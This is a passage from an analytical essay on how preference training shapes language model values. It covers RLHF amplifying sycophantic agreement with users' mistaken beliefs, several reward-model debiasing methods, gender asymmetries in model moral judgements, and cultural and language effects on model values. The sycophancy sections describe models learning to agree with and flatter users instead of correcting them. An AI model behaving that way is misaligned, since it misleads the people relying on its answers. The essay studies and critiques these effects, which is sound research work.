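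$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{starting odds} \times e^{\,\text{reward gap}/w}$$

With a weight of 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten, and even odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model gives the correction about once in 59 replies, although the raters preferred it two times in five.

The starting model's confidence offers some protection. Shapira and colleagues show that training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a mistake. But even a model that begins by agreeing 1% of the time would, with the same raters and a weight of 0.1, end up agreeing 37% of the time.

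Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several drafts and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose the user is mistaken, half of all drafts agree with the user, and the other half correct the mistake. If every agreeing draft scores slightly higher than any correction, the best of four drafts agrees unless all four are corrections, so the user gets an agreeing answer 94% of the time. A larger gap in scores would not change this figure, because the method uses only the ranking of the drafts.

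Average rewards can be a poor guide to what training will do. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten endorses something so dangerous that raters reject it 99 times in 100, but they pick the other agreeing answers 60% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, yet their average reward is slightly lower than that of the corrections, because rewards are on a logarithmic scale, where a few heavy losses outweigh many narrow wins. Very gentle training would make the model agree a little less. At a weight of 0.1, however, the model learns to avoid the dangerous answers and give the other agreeing ones, so it agrees 98% of the time.

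Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to a correct answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several drafts, having more drafts to choose from increased agreement on these prompts and reduced it on the others. Overall, a model that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before it.

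These experiments started from finished reward models, so they are better evidence for the effect of optimisation than for the claim that raters cause the tilt towards agreement. Some of the tilt could come from the pretrained model used to build the reward model. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the tilt should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A developer could test this by having other people rate the same answers, but so far it is a conjecture.

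They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the gap and keep the model at its starting rate of agreement. They prove that a penalty of this form changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from increasing. They have not yet measured how well it preserves the other benefits of training. Papadatos and Freedman did reduce sycophancy with a similar penalty in 2024.

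Penalizing a model for agreeing with users' false beliefs requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone to decide which beliefs are false. A developer can check a claim about Australia's capital in an atlas. But if a user writes that carpentry is a job for men, the developer must first decide whether the user has made a factual error, expressed a value, or both.

### What a 60% majority can mean

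Many prompts have no correct answer to look up. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is leaving her job to care for her father. One answer supports her decision and another questions it, and 60% of 1,000 raters choose the supportive one.

Perhaps all the raters share a bias. Each would, on reflection, find the two answers equally good, but picks the supportive one 60% of the time because supporting someone feels pleasant. Or perhaps the raters form two groups with opposed values, with 600 who put family duty first and always choose support, and 400 who put independence first and always choose the challenge. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, and training with a weight of 0.1 produces the same model, which favors the supportive answer 58 to 1.

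The developer can't tell from the total whether the raters share a bias or have opposed values. If they share a bias, she should correct for it. If they have opposed values, there may be no error to correct, but training has all but erased the view of 400 people.

Asking each rater the same question ten times would help distinguish a shared bias from opposed values. With a shared bias, most people would choose support about six times, whereas with opposed values, 600 would choose it every time and 400 never would. But this would show only how the judgements are distributed, not which are mistaken. The 600 who always choose support may include many who would support a daughter's decision to give up work but question a son's.

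### Removing a bias that somebody has named

Reward models often learn to favour features that merely accompany good answers, such as length. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) propose first finding the features that matter, then training the reward model only on those. They assume that a few hidden factors, such as accuracy, tone and wordiness, generate each prompt and answer.

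In the simpler version of Ng and colleagues' method, the developer names the bias and supplies a measure of it, such as word count. The method looks for the factors that are statistically independent of this measure and discards the rest. Ng and colleagues prove that it can recover the independent factors as a group if the factors tied to the bias change enough when the measure changes. Tests on artificial and real text supported the method.

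The proof depends on a strict definition of bias, under which anything that varies with the named measure counts as spurious. If longer answers in the data are also more complete, completeness counts as spurious too, and a developer who wants to keep it will lose it. The same problem arises with sycophancy. Users are often right, so in ordinary data an answer that agrees with the user is more likely to be true, and removing everything connected with agreement would remove some of the truth. The developer could avoid this by collecting prompts in which users are wrong as often as they are right, but she would need to know when they are wrong.

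### Removing a bias that nobody has named

The more ambitious version compares individual raters and doesn't require a named bias. Each rater's score depends on some of the hidden factors. In an example from the paper, one rater's score depends on factors 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another's on factors 3, 4 and 5. The method keeps factors 3 and 4, which both raters use. Ng and colleagues say this contributes to learning common human values from varied feedback.

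Apart from some technical conditions, their proof assumes that every rater cares about every factor that really matters, and that no spurious factor influences all raters. The researchers acknowledge that a spurious factor shared by everyone would be indistinguishable from a real one. Averaging across cultures has the same limit, since it doesn't remove an error common to all of them.

The rule gives odd results in the case of the woman who leaves her job. The method keeps support as a value if every rater is drawn to supportive answers, but discards independence if just one rater in 1,000 doesn't care about it. A single careless rater who ignores accuracy would remove accuracy too. A developer would probably relax the rule to keep whatever most raters respond to, but that would preserve any prejudice most of them hold and remove values held by only a few. The rule replaces a judgement about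 each bias with one general judgement, that people's real values are the ones they share. The experiments concentrate on the version with a named bias, so there is less evidence about how this one works with real raters.

### Measuring disagreement with anchors

A repair can also aim to show disagreement instead of removing it. The Bradley-Terry model has no separate place for disagreement, so a divided vote simply produces a small reward gap. A Gaussian reward model gives every answer two numbers, an average reward r and a spread s that represents how much people's judgements of the answer vary. The chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

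$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone cannot determine these averages and spreads. Multiplying all of them by the same amount leaves the predicted votes unchanged. For example, a 60% vote for one answer over another fits averages 0.36 apart with a spread of 1, and also averages 3.6 apart with a spread of 10. People in the second case disagree ten times as much on the model's scale, but no number of further comparisons would reveal the difference.

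Their solution is to add anchors, which are two fixed quality levels, such as "acceptable" and "good". Besides comparing answers, the developer finds out how often each answer reaches each level. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two levels, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the bell curve that correspond to these two shares. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose "acceptable" is at 0 and "good" is at 1. If 84% of judgements call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the answer's average and spread are both 1. If only 69% call another answer acceptable and 50% still call it good, its average is also 1 but its spread is 2. Comparing the two answers would produce a tie, but the anchors show that people disagree more about the second.

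This ambiguity is milder than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because changing the scale never turns a better answer into a worse one, but resolving it also achieves less. A large spread may mean that individual raters waver or that two groups have opposed values, and a single bell curve can't represent two separate groups. A bias shared by all the raters raises the average, and is measured as quality on the anchored scale.

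Existing rating datasets also rarely include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models and with language models acting as judges. On four datasets with many divided votes, their method outperformed the alternatives they tried. But if the judging model is sycophantic, it will label too many answers that agree with the user as "good". People could supply the labels instead, but the developer would then have to decide whose idea of "good" to use.

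### Ratings given under strain

The corrections tried so far don't account for changes in a rater's judgment during the day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress and distress may change what people reward. Raters are often contract workers, and some may also label violent or abusive material for the same company. A rater worn down by that work might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and intense emotional comfort.

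Strain could also explain a 60% majority. If rested raters choose the comforting answer 50% of the time and strained raters 70%, and half of all ratings come from strained raters, the overall rate is 60%. Adding raters would not remove the effect if their working conditions stayed the same. Checking whether raters agree with each other wouldn't reveal it, since strain would push them in the same direction.

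Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study, but present no results. They describe the effect as a hypothesis and make no claim about how any particular chatbot was trained. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, with much less about people who compare chatbot answers. Public datasets seldom record how long raters had been working or what they had already seen, so only the companies could run some of the tests. If an audit found a difference between rested and tired raters, researchers would still have to assume that the rested judgement is better, which is reasonable for most tasks.

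### Corrections that create new asymmetries

Developers may also overcorrect, so that a model disadvantages the group it used to favour. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave three OpenAI models short sentences in a child's spelling and asked them to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Half the sentences fitted a stereotype of girls and half a stereotype of boys. GPT-3.5 attributed the sentences that fitted the boys' stereotype to a girl about 54% of the time, and always did so for one about practising football with a cousin called Michael. It attributed those that fitted the girls' stereotype to a boy only 5% of the time. The gap was smaller in GPT-4o, at about 25% against 3%.

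They then asked GPT-4 whether certain acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-4 answered 1 all 50 times for harassing a woman, but averaged 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing one person's life. When the scenario named both people, it rated Amanda's violence against Adam between 6 and 7 and Andrew's violence against Anna between 1 and 2. GPT-4 showed no such bias when the researchers asked it directly to rank moral violations.

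Fulgu and Capraro attribute these results to post-training, probably human feedback that emphasised the inclusion and protection of women. They argue that models usually repeat stereotypes before post-training, and that the asymmetry is too extreme to come from text alone. GPT-3.5 also attributed a sentence about drawing "a boy" as a self-portrait to a girl in nine of ten replies, and it mentioned diversity as a reason in five of them. But a model's account of its own answer is weak evidence about its training, and Fulgu and Capraro did not test a model without post-training.

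The pattern has not held up equally well in newer models. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated the main tests on ten models from nine companies. Results for six of them were:

| Model | Boyish sentences given to a girl | Girlish sentences given to a boy | Abuse of a woman (1–7) | Abuse of a man (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | 9.8% | 1.04 | 6.10 |
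| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.5% | 6.5% | 1.48 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.0% | 11.5% | 4.79 | 5.06 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 39.1% | 15.8% | 4.12 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | 25.0% | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 3.8% | 31.5% | 7.00 | 7.00 |

(A non-binary writer counts as half in the percentages.)

In the sentence test, two models showed the older GPT pattern, three showed the reverse and five showed no clear difference. The results were more consistent in the moral dilemmas. No model rated violence against a woman as more acceptable than the same violence against a man, and six of the ten rated abusing a man as clearly more acceptable. The average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture.

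The two effects probably have different causes. A general overcorrection in favour of women should produce both in the same models, but GPT-5.5 has almost no gap on the sentences and one of the largest on the dilemmas, and Qwen3.6 never gives a boyish sentence to a girl yet entirely rejects abusing a woman. The dilemma is also a strange question asked in a single wording, so even fifty identical answers of 7 are little evidence of what a model would do elsewhere.

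### Harsher on men who ask for advice

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, used situations closer to what people bring to chatbots. They wrote 1,298 stories in which the narrator has behaved badly and asks for an opinion. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has put the money meant for the bees' winter sugar towards something else. Each story has two versions that describe the same behaviour, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

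Ten models answered both versions, and another model analysed the wording of the replies. In conflicts between couples, the replies put the full blame on male narrators an average of 23 percentage points more often than on female ones. GPT-5.4's replies did so for 90% of men and 68% of women. Men received more condemnation and instruction, and women more sympathy and explanation. In public disputes, such as quarrels at work, the blame gap was about 6 points. A second analysing model found a difference in the same direction in 97.5% of the comparisons, and human readers broadly agreed with the analysis.

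In the stories about couples, changing the narrator's gender also changes the partner's, so a male narrator has wronged a woman and a female narrator has wronged a man. The models may be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. The public stories don't specify the other person's gender, so their smaller gap is better evidence of the effect of the narrator's gender alone.

Other studies have found similar results. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, varied the subject of 550 sentences about fairness and found that models judged male subjects less favourably and non-binary ones more favourably. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) reports that when GPT-4-turbo judged matching stories differently, it favoured the woman 85% of the time. However, GPT-4-turbo also had the fewest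 of these differing judgements, so the 85% is based on a small number of cases.

### Whether the asymmetry comes from tuning or from people

People also judge men and women differently in some of these situations. According to Bolzoni and Capraro, FeldmanHall and colleagues found in 2016 that people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman in a moral dilemma, and called this "moral chivalry". *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* compared similar stories by men and women on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. It found no overall effect of gender, but men received harsher verdicts in stories about friendship and relationships. Si and colleagues found the largest gaps in similar conflicts, so models could have learned the difference from text like this.

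Tuning could be a cause of the bias even if the bias has a human source. A mild preference for protecting women could reach the model through the pretraining text, raters or rules that developers wrote, and optimisation could then enlarge it. If 60% of raters preferred a sterner reply to a man, training could lead the model to give men that reply almost every time, just as training amplifies agreement.

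Comparing a model before and after post-training would help to separate these sources. If the pretrained model already treats men and women as differently as the finished one does, the text is the likely source. If the difference appears only afterwards, post-training either created it or brought out a latent association, as Itzhak and colleagues suggested for cognitive biases. Si and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table gives the share of replies that put the full blame on the narrator:

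| Version | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public: man | Public: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 19.3% | 11.8% | 50.6% | 40.7% |
| Tuned to follow instructions | 48.9% | 23.3% | 65.3% | 52.4% |
| Tuned to reason first | 71.5% | 33.1% | 55.5% | 48.7% |

The pretrained model already blamed men more than women in both settings, so tuning did not create the whole asymmetry. Si and colleagues conclude that post-training often amplifies it, and for couples the gap grew from 7.5 points to 25.6 and 38.4 after tuning. But the tuned models also blamed everyone more, so some of that growth would have occurred even if tuning had treated men and women alike.

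The odds formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from tuning that treated men and women differently. The instruction-tuned model has about four times the pretrained model's odds of fully blaming a man. If the odds for women had also risen fourfold, the model would fully blame 35% of them, for a gap of 14 points. It actually fully blames 23%, so about 12 of the 25.6 points would come from the difference in treatment. In the public disputes, the same calculation predicts a gap of 9.5 points, not far from the actual 12.9.

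The estimate comes from one small model with one reply to each prompt, so it could change a good deal with another model or another set of replies. Pretrained models also continue text instead of giving advice, which makes their replies hard to score. In the stories about couples, the pretrained model used more condemning words for women than for men, although it fully blamed men more often.

The comparison also cannot show which part of post-training is responsible. To find out, researchers would need an open model whose developers have published every training stage and the ratings. They could show raters the same reply to a man's story and to a woman's, and check whether the raters' preferences differ. They could then train one reward model on the original ratings and another that scores each reply under both versions of the story and uses the average. If the gap shrank with the averaged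 rewards, the ratings had contributed to it. The remaining gap would include any difference already present in the starting model, because equal rewards multiply unequal starting odds by the same amount.

Averaging the rewards is a fix only if the developer has decided that the narrator's gender should make no difference. Someone could object that a man's threat often puts a woman in greater physical danger than hers puts him, and that good advice should reflect this. The results give this objection limited support. Of all the kinds of conflict between couples, stories involving minor violence had the largest gaps in condemning words and in the seriousness of the reply, but the smallest gap in full blame. The gap in full blame was largest for invasions of privacy, such as listening to a partner's recordings without permission.

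## What models learn from many cultures and languages at once

Countries differ over how men and women should behave towards each other, but a chatbot company usually offers the same model in all of them. Training it on text and ratings from many places could give it the values that people share, a blend of their different values, or the values of whoever produced most of the data. The alternative is to train a separate system for each group, using that group's values.

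### Two groups in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried the alternative with an online game. They recruited 300 American players, 190 who described themselves as White and 110 who described themselves as Latino. Each player controlled a chef who had one minute to cook as many onion soups as possible. Each soup took three onions and earned ten points. A chef in the adjoining kitchen had to walk further for onions and signalled for help. The player could leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this left less time for making soup. Players didn't know that a computer program controlled the other chef.

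In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation among individual players. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so a player's group accounts for only about 4% of the variance in sharing.

Sharing also depended on whether the player had just received help. In the second round, everyone moved to the harder kitchen, and the program shared its onions with half of them. When they returned to the easier kitchen for the third round, the players who had received help roughly doubled their own sharing, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between Latino and White players was no longer statistically significant. A system that learned from the third round would therefore have inferred different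 values for the same people than one that learned from the first.

The researchers cut the recordings of the first round into 2,958 traces, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when she put it down. In 476 of these, the onion ended up on the shared counter. From the traces they inferred one reward function for the Latino players and another for the White players. Each function calculates a reward from 18 numbers that describe the state of the kitchen. Both groups put a high value on onions in their own pot. If that value is set to 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 to the Latino players and 0.08 to the White players.

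Oliveira and colleagues then applied the two functions to six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same in one. In all six, the function learned from Latino players assigned sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the one learned from White players. The researchers also tested a task where an agent with a regular income can give money to a poorer one. After they matched onions to money by hand, the agent using the function learned from Latino players donated more often.

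An agent that only copied the players' movements could not have done this, so inferring rewards has an advantage. But nobody watched people from either group in the new kitchens or gave them money to donate. The tests therefore show how an agent with the inferred rewards behaves, but not whether the players would have behaved the same way. The researchers suggest running the donation task with people, and say a mismatch would mean the agent had learned the culture wrongly.

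### Generosity or a misjudged cost

To infer rewards, Oliveira and colleagues had to assume a planner. They used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the probability of a path τ through the game rises exponentially with its total reward:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole paths instead of single choices. It does not model systematic mistakes, so it cannot distinguish a generous player from one who misjudges how much they lose by helping.

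Suppose a player who hands over an onion gives up three points' worth of soup. One player knows this and values helping at four points. Another values helping at only two points but thinks she gives up only one. Both think helping is worth one point more than cooking, so if these are the only options, each helps 73% of the time. An observer who assumes that both know how much they give up will conclude that both value helping at four points.

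Players may also have helped because they expected a favour in return or took the signal as an instruction. The study didn't measure their beliefs or intentions. It paid them for taking part, not for the soups they delivered, so helping cost them no money. Asking players how much time they thought they lost per onion would be a simple way to check whether the two groups differed in generosity or in their estimates of that time.

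Gender may also account for some of what the agents learned as a cultural difference. Men shared more than women, and 48% of the Latino players were men, compared with 22% of the White players. The difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, but they divided the training traces only by group.

Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that a company could use such an approach to fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. This could respect local values, but it could also produce social bias. For example, a company would be stereotyping a Latino customer if it gave her a more self-sacrificing assistant because of a 4% effect.

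Pooling the 300 players would not have been neutral either. Their average of about 0.18 onions shared per soup is closer to the White players' figure only because there were more White players.

### The values a model shows by default

Language models learn from a great many people, but some societies supply much more of the text than others. Psychologists coined the acronym WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, to warn that such societies supply far more than their share of the subjects in psychological research. A model trained mostly on English text has a similar problem. Atari and colleagues reported in 2023 that the greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, measured by how much its people's survey answers differ from Americans', the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people.

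Mixing cultures in the training text may give a model the values of the people who wrote most of it. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Joseph (2025) gives the example of teachers in Seattle and East Asia who ask a chatbot how to get on better with their students. They are likely to receive similar advice, although their students may expect different things from a teacher.

A model has learned more than its default answers show. It may answer like an American when nobody mentions a country, and still be able to say what most Nigerians think about divorce. Researchers have tested this ability by naming the country in the question.

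### Predicting what other countries think

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared five small, old models with two surveys. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they found 19 kinds of behaviour, such as divorce and cheating on taxes. A 2013 Pew Research Center survey covered eight topics in 39 countries. The researchers tested each model on pairs of sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". The model's score for that country and topic was the difference between the log probabilities it gave the two sentences.

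The models made countries look much more alike than they are. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but 0.004 to 0.021 in the models. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because log-probability differences and survey answers are measured in different units. But even in a comparison that doesn't depend on units, the topics on which a model's scores varied most were not reliably those on which countries disagreed most. With so few topics, though, only a strong relationship would have shown up.

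A larger study by the same group reached a more favourable result. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, correlated about 20 models' scores with the same surveys. These are some of the results:

| Model | How the researchers obtained the score | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Asked for a number | 0.50 | 0.62 |
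| GPT-4o mini | Asked for a number | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | Compared sentence probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Compared sentence probabilities | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 72B | Compared sentence probabilities | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | Compared sentence probabilities | −0.33 | −0.60 |

The researchers conclude that larger models and those tuned to follow instructions often match the surveys better. But Llama 3.3 scores close to zero, even though it is large, recent for this group and tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI's interface doesn't provide the probabilities, so the researchers had to ask its models for a rating, and they warn against comparing the two kinds of score directly. GPT-4o may have learned more about other countries, or asking for a number may be a better way to find out what a model has learned.

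A model can achieve a high correlation without having learned how cultures differ. People almost everywhere judge stealing more harshly than divorce, so a model can do well even if its scores reflect only differences between topics. If those differences made up half of the variance in the survey, a model that gave every country the world average for each topic would achieve a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, which is higher than any figure in the table. Correlating the scores across countries for one topic at a time would be a stricter test.

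Both studies also mistakenly replaced missing answers to the World Values Survey with zero, on a scale that runs from 1 to 10. If a fifth of a country's respondents gave no answer and the rest averaged 5, the country would appear to average 4. Countries where more people declined to answer would seem more disapproving than they are.

A model that perfectly predicted what people in every country value would have learned facts about those values without adopting any country's values as its own. A user could draw on those facts by naming a country. This helps explain why the results of Mohammadi and colleagues can look better than those of Atari and colleagues, who measured the values a model shows when nobody names a country.

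### The same dilemmas in six languages

Most users don't name their country, but they do write in a language, and a model could take this as a cue. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish and asked whether an action was permissible. For one set of dilemmas, people had supplied the reference answers separately in each language. The researchers scored agreement with the majority using F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect:

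| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The models agreed most with English speakers, even though the researchers judged the answers in each language by that language's own standard. Translation doesn't explain this, since the dilemmas were available natively in all six languages. On another set, for which Chinese annotators supplied the answers, the models did best in Russian (0.51) and slightly better in English than in Chinese.

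The Hindi score is low enough to suggest that the models may simply be bad at moral questions in Hindi, rather than imposing English-speaking values on Hindi speakers. If the correct answers were evenly split between yes and no, a model that gave the same verdict on every dilemma would score about 0.33. If the models were imposing English-speaking values, their mistakes in Hindi should match English speakers' answers to the same dilemmas, whereas mistakes from poor comprehension should show no such pattern.

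The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues examined the explanations given by Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the 13 models, and had another model label the ethical theory behind each. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was more common. They interpret this as a shared, Western-leaning way of reasoning. This interpretation relies on one model's explanations and on labels that an expert checked for only 40 of them, all in English or Hindi. People in every culture also mention consequences when they explain a decision, even though few of them are utilitarians.

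The models didn't copy their reasons from the training text. Only about 3% of the wording in more than 26,000 responses matched that text exactly. The training text most closely related to a response varied by language, so the models apparently learned a similar style of reasoning from different sources.

### Story morals in fourteen languages

Open questions leave more room for cultural differences than yes-or-no verdicts do. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into all 14 languages. Three people per language read each summary and wrote down its moral, which gave 588 human answers. Wu and Piper then asked models to answer as native speakers from the same countries.

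The morals GPT-4o and Gemini wrote were close in meaning to the human ones, and people who compared them preferred the models'. But the models' morals varied much less from language to language and often repeated a few widely shared values. For the Korean story, GPT-4o wrote in two languages that selfless love matters or brings rewards, while two human readers wrote about fate.

But people's answers differed little by culture. On a measure of similarity in meaning, morals written in different languages averaged 0.42, and those written in the same language averaged only about 0.01 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the variety the models failed to reproduce may therefore come from disagreement between individuals within each country. Training a separate model for each country would not restore that variety if each model still gave only its country's most typical answer.

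### Nineteen models and 3,991 political figures

The prompt's language and the model's origin both affect the political opinions a model expresses. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) examined 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia and the Middle East. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the findings have since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

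The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in the six official languages of the United Nations, rather than asking for its opinions of them. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how favourably the writer seemed to regard the person. They also labelled the figures with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings of the figures with each of 61 such labels.

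One dimension, from progressive and pluralist to conservative and nationalist, accounted for 54.7% of the variation in these averages. Answers in English, French and Spanish were nearer the progressive end, and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were nearer the conservative end. The same model could express different sympathies in different languages. A model's region of origin had a similar effect, which added to the effect of language. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

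Buyl and colleagues infer that models reflect their creators' worldview, but a developer's region also affects the text it collects, the raters it hires and the laws it must obey. Their results don't show which of these matters. The regional average for Arab countries is based on only two models, and the one for Russia on only three. Every model also graded its own descriptions, so a model that grades harshly would seem more critical of the subjects it described. American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values, so a developer's country doesn't determine its model's politics.

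Buyl and colleagues found that changing the language moved models in roughly the direction one would expect from the region where it is spoken, whereas Farid and colleagues found no consistent match with local values. The difference probably comes mostly from what each study measured. Newspapers and encyclopaedias in different languages describe the same politician differently, and a model can pick up the tone from the text. It has no such description to draw on when given a dilemma about whether to break a promise. Buyl and colleagues also compared models only with one another, while Farid and colleagues compared them with people, a harder test. The models differed too. The first study used mostly large commercial systems from 2024, and the second used open ones, some released in 2026.

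The models learned several outlooks and switched between them to some extent, depending on the language or the country named. These results are evidence against the idea that mixing cultures produces one uniform blend. English-speaking culture strongly influenced the models' default behavior, and the switching was unreliable, especially in languages where the models performed poorly.

### Why models agree with one another

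Even so, models from different companies agree about a good deal, though this is not necessarily evidence of universal values. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for common ground inside 14 models from Western and Chinese developers, half of them before instruction tuning and half after. They started from a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

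To find how a model represents care, the researchers gave it short scenarios about care and others about different concerns, and recorded its internal activity as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for the other scenarios from the average for care gives a direction, v. A new text then gets a score for how far its own activity, h, points in that direction:

$$s = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

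The researchers tested these directions in the models' activity on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The models distinguished the five concerns much as the human labellers did. This structure was present after pretraining, and post-training changed only parts of it. Pushing a model's activity along one of these directions also shifted its moral judgements, so the model was using these representations.

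Shared tuning therefore can't be the only reason models resemble each other. But models can distinguish the same moral concerns and still give them different weight. Two students can both tell loyalty from fairness and still disagree about whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. Chinese and Western developers may also have trained their models on much of the same web text, in which case the resemblance doesn't show that separate cultures arrived at the same concepts.

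Models can also agree with each other more than people do. Suppose 60% of people in each of ten countries would put honesty before kindness. Ten models, each trained on one country's text, would be unanimous if each always gave its country's most common answer, even though 40% of people in every country disagreed. Post-training can increase agreement further, as it did when it led hiring models to reject more of the same applicants. This extra agreement comes from how developers build and train the models.

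### Telling shared values from shared training

Researchers could separate these causes by varying the text and the tuning independently. They would pretrain identical models on text from separate cultures, then tune some of them on the same ratings and others on ratings from their own culture. A further set would start from the same mixed text and receive different tuning. If one cause accounted for all the agreement about some value, the results would be:

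| Cause of the agreement | Separate text, separate tuning | Separate text, same tuning | Same text, separate tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the cultures share | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Shared text | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Shared tuning | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

The first column is decisive because only the shared-values explanation predicts that models with no text or tuning in common will agree. None of the language model experiments described here tested such models. Oliveira and colleagues did have models learn from two groups separately, but both groups lived in the United States and played an American-designed game, and the study covered only one kind of generosity.

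Keeping each culture's text separate would be difficult. Arabic and Hindi websites contain translations from English, and people around the world watch the same films and use the same chatbots. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the morals their human readers submitted because the responses looked too much like a chatbot's. Researchers could use older texts, but these are scarcer and leave out most people who couldn't write. Models trained on too little text might also disagree because they had learned badly, so researchers would first have to check that each model's answers matched those of people from its own culture.

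If the models still agreed, this would be good evidence that the cultures share a value. But the models would also agree on a prejudice common to all the cultures, such as the belief that carpentry is a job for men.
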